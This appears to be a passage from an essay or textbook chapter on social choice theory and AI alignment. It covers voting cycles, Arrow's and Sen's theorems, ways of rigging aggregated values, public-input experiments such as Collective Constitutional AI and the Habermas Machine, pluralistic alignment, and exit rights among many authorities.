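| Opening vote | Winner | Deciding vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty or tradition | Liberty | Liberty or equality | Equality |
| Tradition or equality | Tradition | Tradition or liberty | Liberty |
| Equality or liberty | Equality | Equality or tradition | Tradition |

The ideal that enters the voting last always wins, so an official who sets the order chooses the country's ideal, even though everyone votes honestly and every vote counts equally.

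Such cycles can be rare. If three voters each rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle. Cycles disappear when the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter prefers options closer to her favourite. But if Berlin was right that values do not fit on one scale, ideals of society will often not line up this way.

A cleverer voting rule cannot remove the difficulty completely. When there are at least three options, Arrow's theorem of 1951 rules out any method of combining rankings that always gives a consistent result and meets all of these conditions:

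- The rule works however people rank the options.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

For example, a government could give each ideal two points for every group that ranks it top and one point for every group that ranks it in the middle. This method breaks the condition about pairs, because people can change whether equality or liberty scores higher by moving tradition up or down their lists. It also produces no winner in the country with three groups, since each ideal gets 3 points.

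The theorem covers only rankings, so a rule that also used how strongly people feel could avoid its conclusion. That rule would require comparing one person's feelings with another's, which is as disputed as the choice of weights in a welfare function. Voting is still a good way to remove a bad government, but officials who say that a vote revealed the people's ideal are claiming too much, because an equally reasonable voting rule might have produced a different one.

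In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed that even unanimous preferences can conflict with personal liberty. His example involves two neighbours, whom he later called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

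Suppose each man may decide whether to read the book himself when the alternative is that nobody reads it. Lewd would read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude would not, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads". The rankings go round in a circle:

Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads > Lewd reads

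Sen proved that no rule can always respect even one such personal choice for each of two people and also follow every unanimous preference. The conflict arises because each man cares what the other reads. They could make a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone, but someone would have to watch them to enforce it. A government could instead ignore people's preferences about their neighbours' reading. An AI system built to satisfy as many preferences as possible would need a similar rule, or it would count every neighbour's wish that the strike organiser stay at home.

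### Three ways to rig the count

Some researchers want AI to follow the combined values of society, so that its designers do not impose their own. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how people can rig such a system by changing whose values count, what those values appear to be, or how the system combines them.

In the country with 100 families, suppose 55 want the state to protect the pastures and 45 do not. A ministry that wants to close the pastures could get its way by any of Baum's methods:

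- **Who counts:** It lets only families with a fixed address vote. The 15 herding families, who all want protection, have none, so the pastures lose by 45 to 40.
- **What they value:** It asks whether hard-working farmers should pay for other people's grass. Six supporters change their answer, and the pastures lose by 51 to 49.
- **How it combines the answers:** It divides the country into five districts of 20 families and counts districts. If the supporters number 19, 18, 6, 6 and 6, they lose by three districts to two.

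Politicians have used all of these methods. Baum's examples include the violence that kept Black Americans from voting and the drawing of district boundaries to favour one party. Some of the distortion is centuries old. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on animals and future generations, and that they would have a larger say in any survey of human values today if colonisers had not killed so many of them.

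Designers who ask the public to settle these questions are still responsible, because they must first decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Baum concludes that they need an ethical standard from outside the vote. This weakens any government's claim that its AI simply carries out the will of the people. A vote held under an unfair procedure can still be worthwhile, because people can use it to create a fairer procedure, as when New Zealand's parliament, elected only by men, gave women the vote.

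### Approval that the system itself produced

A government can also change people's values before it asks about them, as the ministry of harmony does with its tutor. If approval of the ministry rose from 40 to 90 per cent over 25 years, the ministry might say people had learned from experience, and some might have. But approval would probably have risen as much if the tutor had merely kept people from hearing objections.

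The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for power should not count if that same power produced the acceptance. A strict reading of this rules out too much, since democracies also teach schoolchildren to approve of democracy. A more useful test is whether people had a fair chance to reject the lesson, which requires that they heard its critics, knew people who lived differently, and could safely say no.

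An honest government could test whether people's approval results from the tutor's influence. It could record people's opinions before the programme started, leave some randomly chosen schools without the tutor, and compare the pupils later. A government that wanted to hide the tutor's influence would refuse to leave any school out. An honest government could also tell people how the programme had tried to influence them and then ask again, since Chinese students' support for social credit fell once they learned how officials could use it against critics. If approval survived these tests, it would deserve more weight.

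### Principles that people could accept despite their differences

If votes and approval can mislead, a government might look for principles that people with different moral views all have reason to accept. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, takes this approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, which does not require proving that one moral theory is true.

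The values could come from what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, a Muslim, a Buddhist and an atheist might all oppose torture. Human rights are the obvious candidate for such a consensus on AI, but Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of one.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would probably choose different principles for different kinds of AI, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. In 2023 Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the idea with a tree-harvesting game in which some players had much better land than others. Players who did not yet know which land they would have were more likely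 to choose an AI assistant that helped the worst-off player.

The veil gives people a reason to protect minorities, because anyone might turn out to belong to one. How much protection they would choose depends on how much risk they would accept. Suppose all 100 families farm and gain 3 points each from living alike. Someone behind the veil then has a 60 per cent chance of 13 points and a 40 per cent chance of 7, for an average of 10.6. If families choose for themselves, she is certain of 10. Someone willing to risk getting 7 would choose universal farming for its higher average, while a more cautious person would let families choose.

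A devout believer might also refuse to take part. She could say that her faith is the most important thing she knows, and that a choice made without it would not be hers. Gabriel's approach therefore works best for principles that let her keep her faith, such as protection from violence, and worst for a complete ideal of society.

### Asking the public

Researchers have tried several ways of letting ordinary people set values for AI. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with the one Anthropic used at the time.

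They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests and had similar political leanings, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

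The researchers left out statements that divided the participants, including one that AI should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective equality. Leaving them out was sensible if the aim was to find common ground, but it also removed the kind of question for which people most need a fair procedure.

Google DeepMind researchers described the Habermas Machine in 2024. They designed it for divisive questions, such as whether to lower the voting age, and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked one using a voting rule that can choose a winner even when majorities form a cycle. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

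Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. This is good evidence that AI can help people write a statement they can all endorse, but weaker evidence that they reached a good answer, because the system did not check facts. A government that controlled such a mediator could slightly bias every draft towards its own view, and group members who saw only the finished statement might not notice.

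In August 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 people from many countries had ranked possible answers to sensitive questions for it. The company compared their choices with its Model Spec, found broad agreement, and changed some passages where people disagreed with the Spec. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to accept.

All three exercises were advisory. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) cites work that distinguishes such advice from procedures that bind an organisation or let the public decide how it makes its rules. A citizens' panel can have more authority if voters get the final say. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Assembly members had time to hear evidence, which most voters lack, and the referendum gave a say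 to millions of people outside the assembly.

### Models that represent many views

Developers could build models that represent several answers rather than one for everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should give up her job to care for her father.

| Approach | What the chatbot does | Main difficulty |
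|---|---|---|
| Presenting several views | Sets out the range of reasonable answers | Someone decides which answers are reasonable |
| Adapting to the user | Answers from the woman's own tradition | She may never hear a challenge to it |
| Matching a population | Says yes in 60 per cent of conversations if 60 per cent of people would | Her advice depends on chance, and the model copies popular prejudices |

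Presenting several views helps most when pluralism means the freedom to argue, because it exposes people to ideas they do not share. Adapting to the user does more to help people live by the views they already hold. Matching the views of a population makes more sense for predicting survey results than for advising a daughter.

However, the options that a model offers may all share one hidden framework. Mushkani calls this "ontological flattening", which means forcing disputed meanings into fixed categories that people cannot challenge. One of Mushkani's examples is a two-year project with 30 community organisations to make an image generator produce images of more welcoming public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which were reduced in workshops to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the developers used majority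 votes to train the model.

Overall, evaluators preferred the new model's images to the old one's, but they often gave a neutral answer. Mushkani argues that a neutral answer may reflect ambiguity or a disagreement that no one should force into a choice between two pictures. A resident who values a street because her parents' shop was there cannot express this in a score for comfort. Similarly, the ministry's chatbot could offer the strike organiser five ways to resolve a quarrel with her employer, each from a different culture, but all five would assume that a quarrel should end.

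Any computer system needs categories, and Mushkani accepts simplification if developers explain it, keep a record of dissent, and let the people affected demand changes. Meeting these conditions is harder for a government than running a survey, because residents could reject the ministry's definition of harmony as well as its methods.

Plural input can also serve a harmful purpose. Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Slurry-as-a-Service*, a satire about a company whose AI chooses people to grind into food. The company consults 32 communities and adjusts its system to choose the elderly, immigrants and dissidents at the rates each community prefers. By the company's own measures, the product is highly inclusive. In a footnote, Hong and colleagues say they do not think all work on alignment is evil. They worry that people who treat values as a technical problem may never ask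 whether anyone should build the system.

The ministry could imitate this company by asking each district how it wants officials to discourage strikes. Northerners might choose polite advice and southerners small fines, and the ministry could truthfully report that it had respected local culture. Baum suggests combining public input with a standard that does not depend on that input. If the standard protected the right to strike, consultation could not remove it.

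### When a vote makes everyone alike

Masley warns that people can use the language of democracy to impose uniformity. He imagines a town where 80 per cent of the residents are Catholic and 10 per cent are Muslim. If residents vote on everything that anyone builds, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque, even though every resident has an equal vote, because most voters think it would teach a false religion.

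Masley makes a similar argument about language models. If Americans voted on a model's values, he expects that its answers would become much more conservative and express uncertainty about evolution. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, but Masley is glad that the main models' answers do not reflect this. He would rather let communities with very different outlooks have powerful models of their own.

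The mosque example is convincing because the town does not need one religion. Residents could still fairly vote on how many parking spaces any large building must have, since they all need to follow the same traffic rules. Applied to AI, this means people would vote on matters they must share, such as how a public agency handles complaints, but choose their own AI tutors and advisers.

Separate models would not suit everyone. A small, poor community may be unable to pay for a good one, and a group that talks only to its own model may lose touch with its neighbours. Masley also makes an exception for a future in which AI determines almost everything that happens on Earth. He says even the Taliban's opinions would be relevant then, because nobody could decline to use the system.

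### Many authorities and the right to leave

People can also divide the choice of values among several authorities, so that none needs the right ruled out in STANDING. *Positive Alignment* calls for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single point of control. Courts, provinces, schools and religious communities could each set some values for the AI they use, and people who disliked the result could appeal to another authority or leave.

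The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a similar arrangement in 1974. His utopia was a framework in which people could found any kind of community they liked, as long as members were free to leave. Under this framework, farmers could live strictly by the state's index while herders ignored it. Unlike a national vote, it does not require the groups to agree on a ranking of equality, liberty and tradition.

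Departures also put pressure on rulers. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Their leaving showed what they thought of the country more reliably than its elections did. The wall also showed that a right to leave gives people little protection if the ruler they want to escape can cancel it.

Someone who leaves a community can lose her job, her language and her friends, so staying is weak evidence of consent. Children can't leave on their own, and their upbringing affects whether they could manage elsewhere. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents, who belong to a traditional Christian community, take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The ruling protected the Amish way of life, but a child who later wanted to be an engineer would have missed years of schooling.

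Even a country with many jurisdictions needs a common authority to keep borders open, guarantee children a basic education and settle disputes over shared rivers. That authority could abuse its power, but its task is much narrower than choosing an ideal for everyone. People who disagree about how to live can more easily agree that nobody should be stopped from leaving a jurisdiction.

AI could make leaving a country less useful even if people remain free to go. If governments share their records, a person's new government can see their low score or a note about a strike. Many jurisdictions might also buy their models from the same few companies. The strike organiser could move abroad with her daughter and find that the new school uses the same AI tutor.
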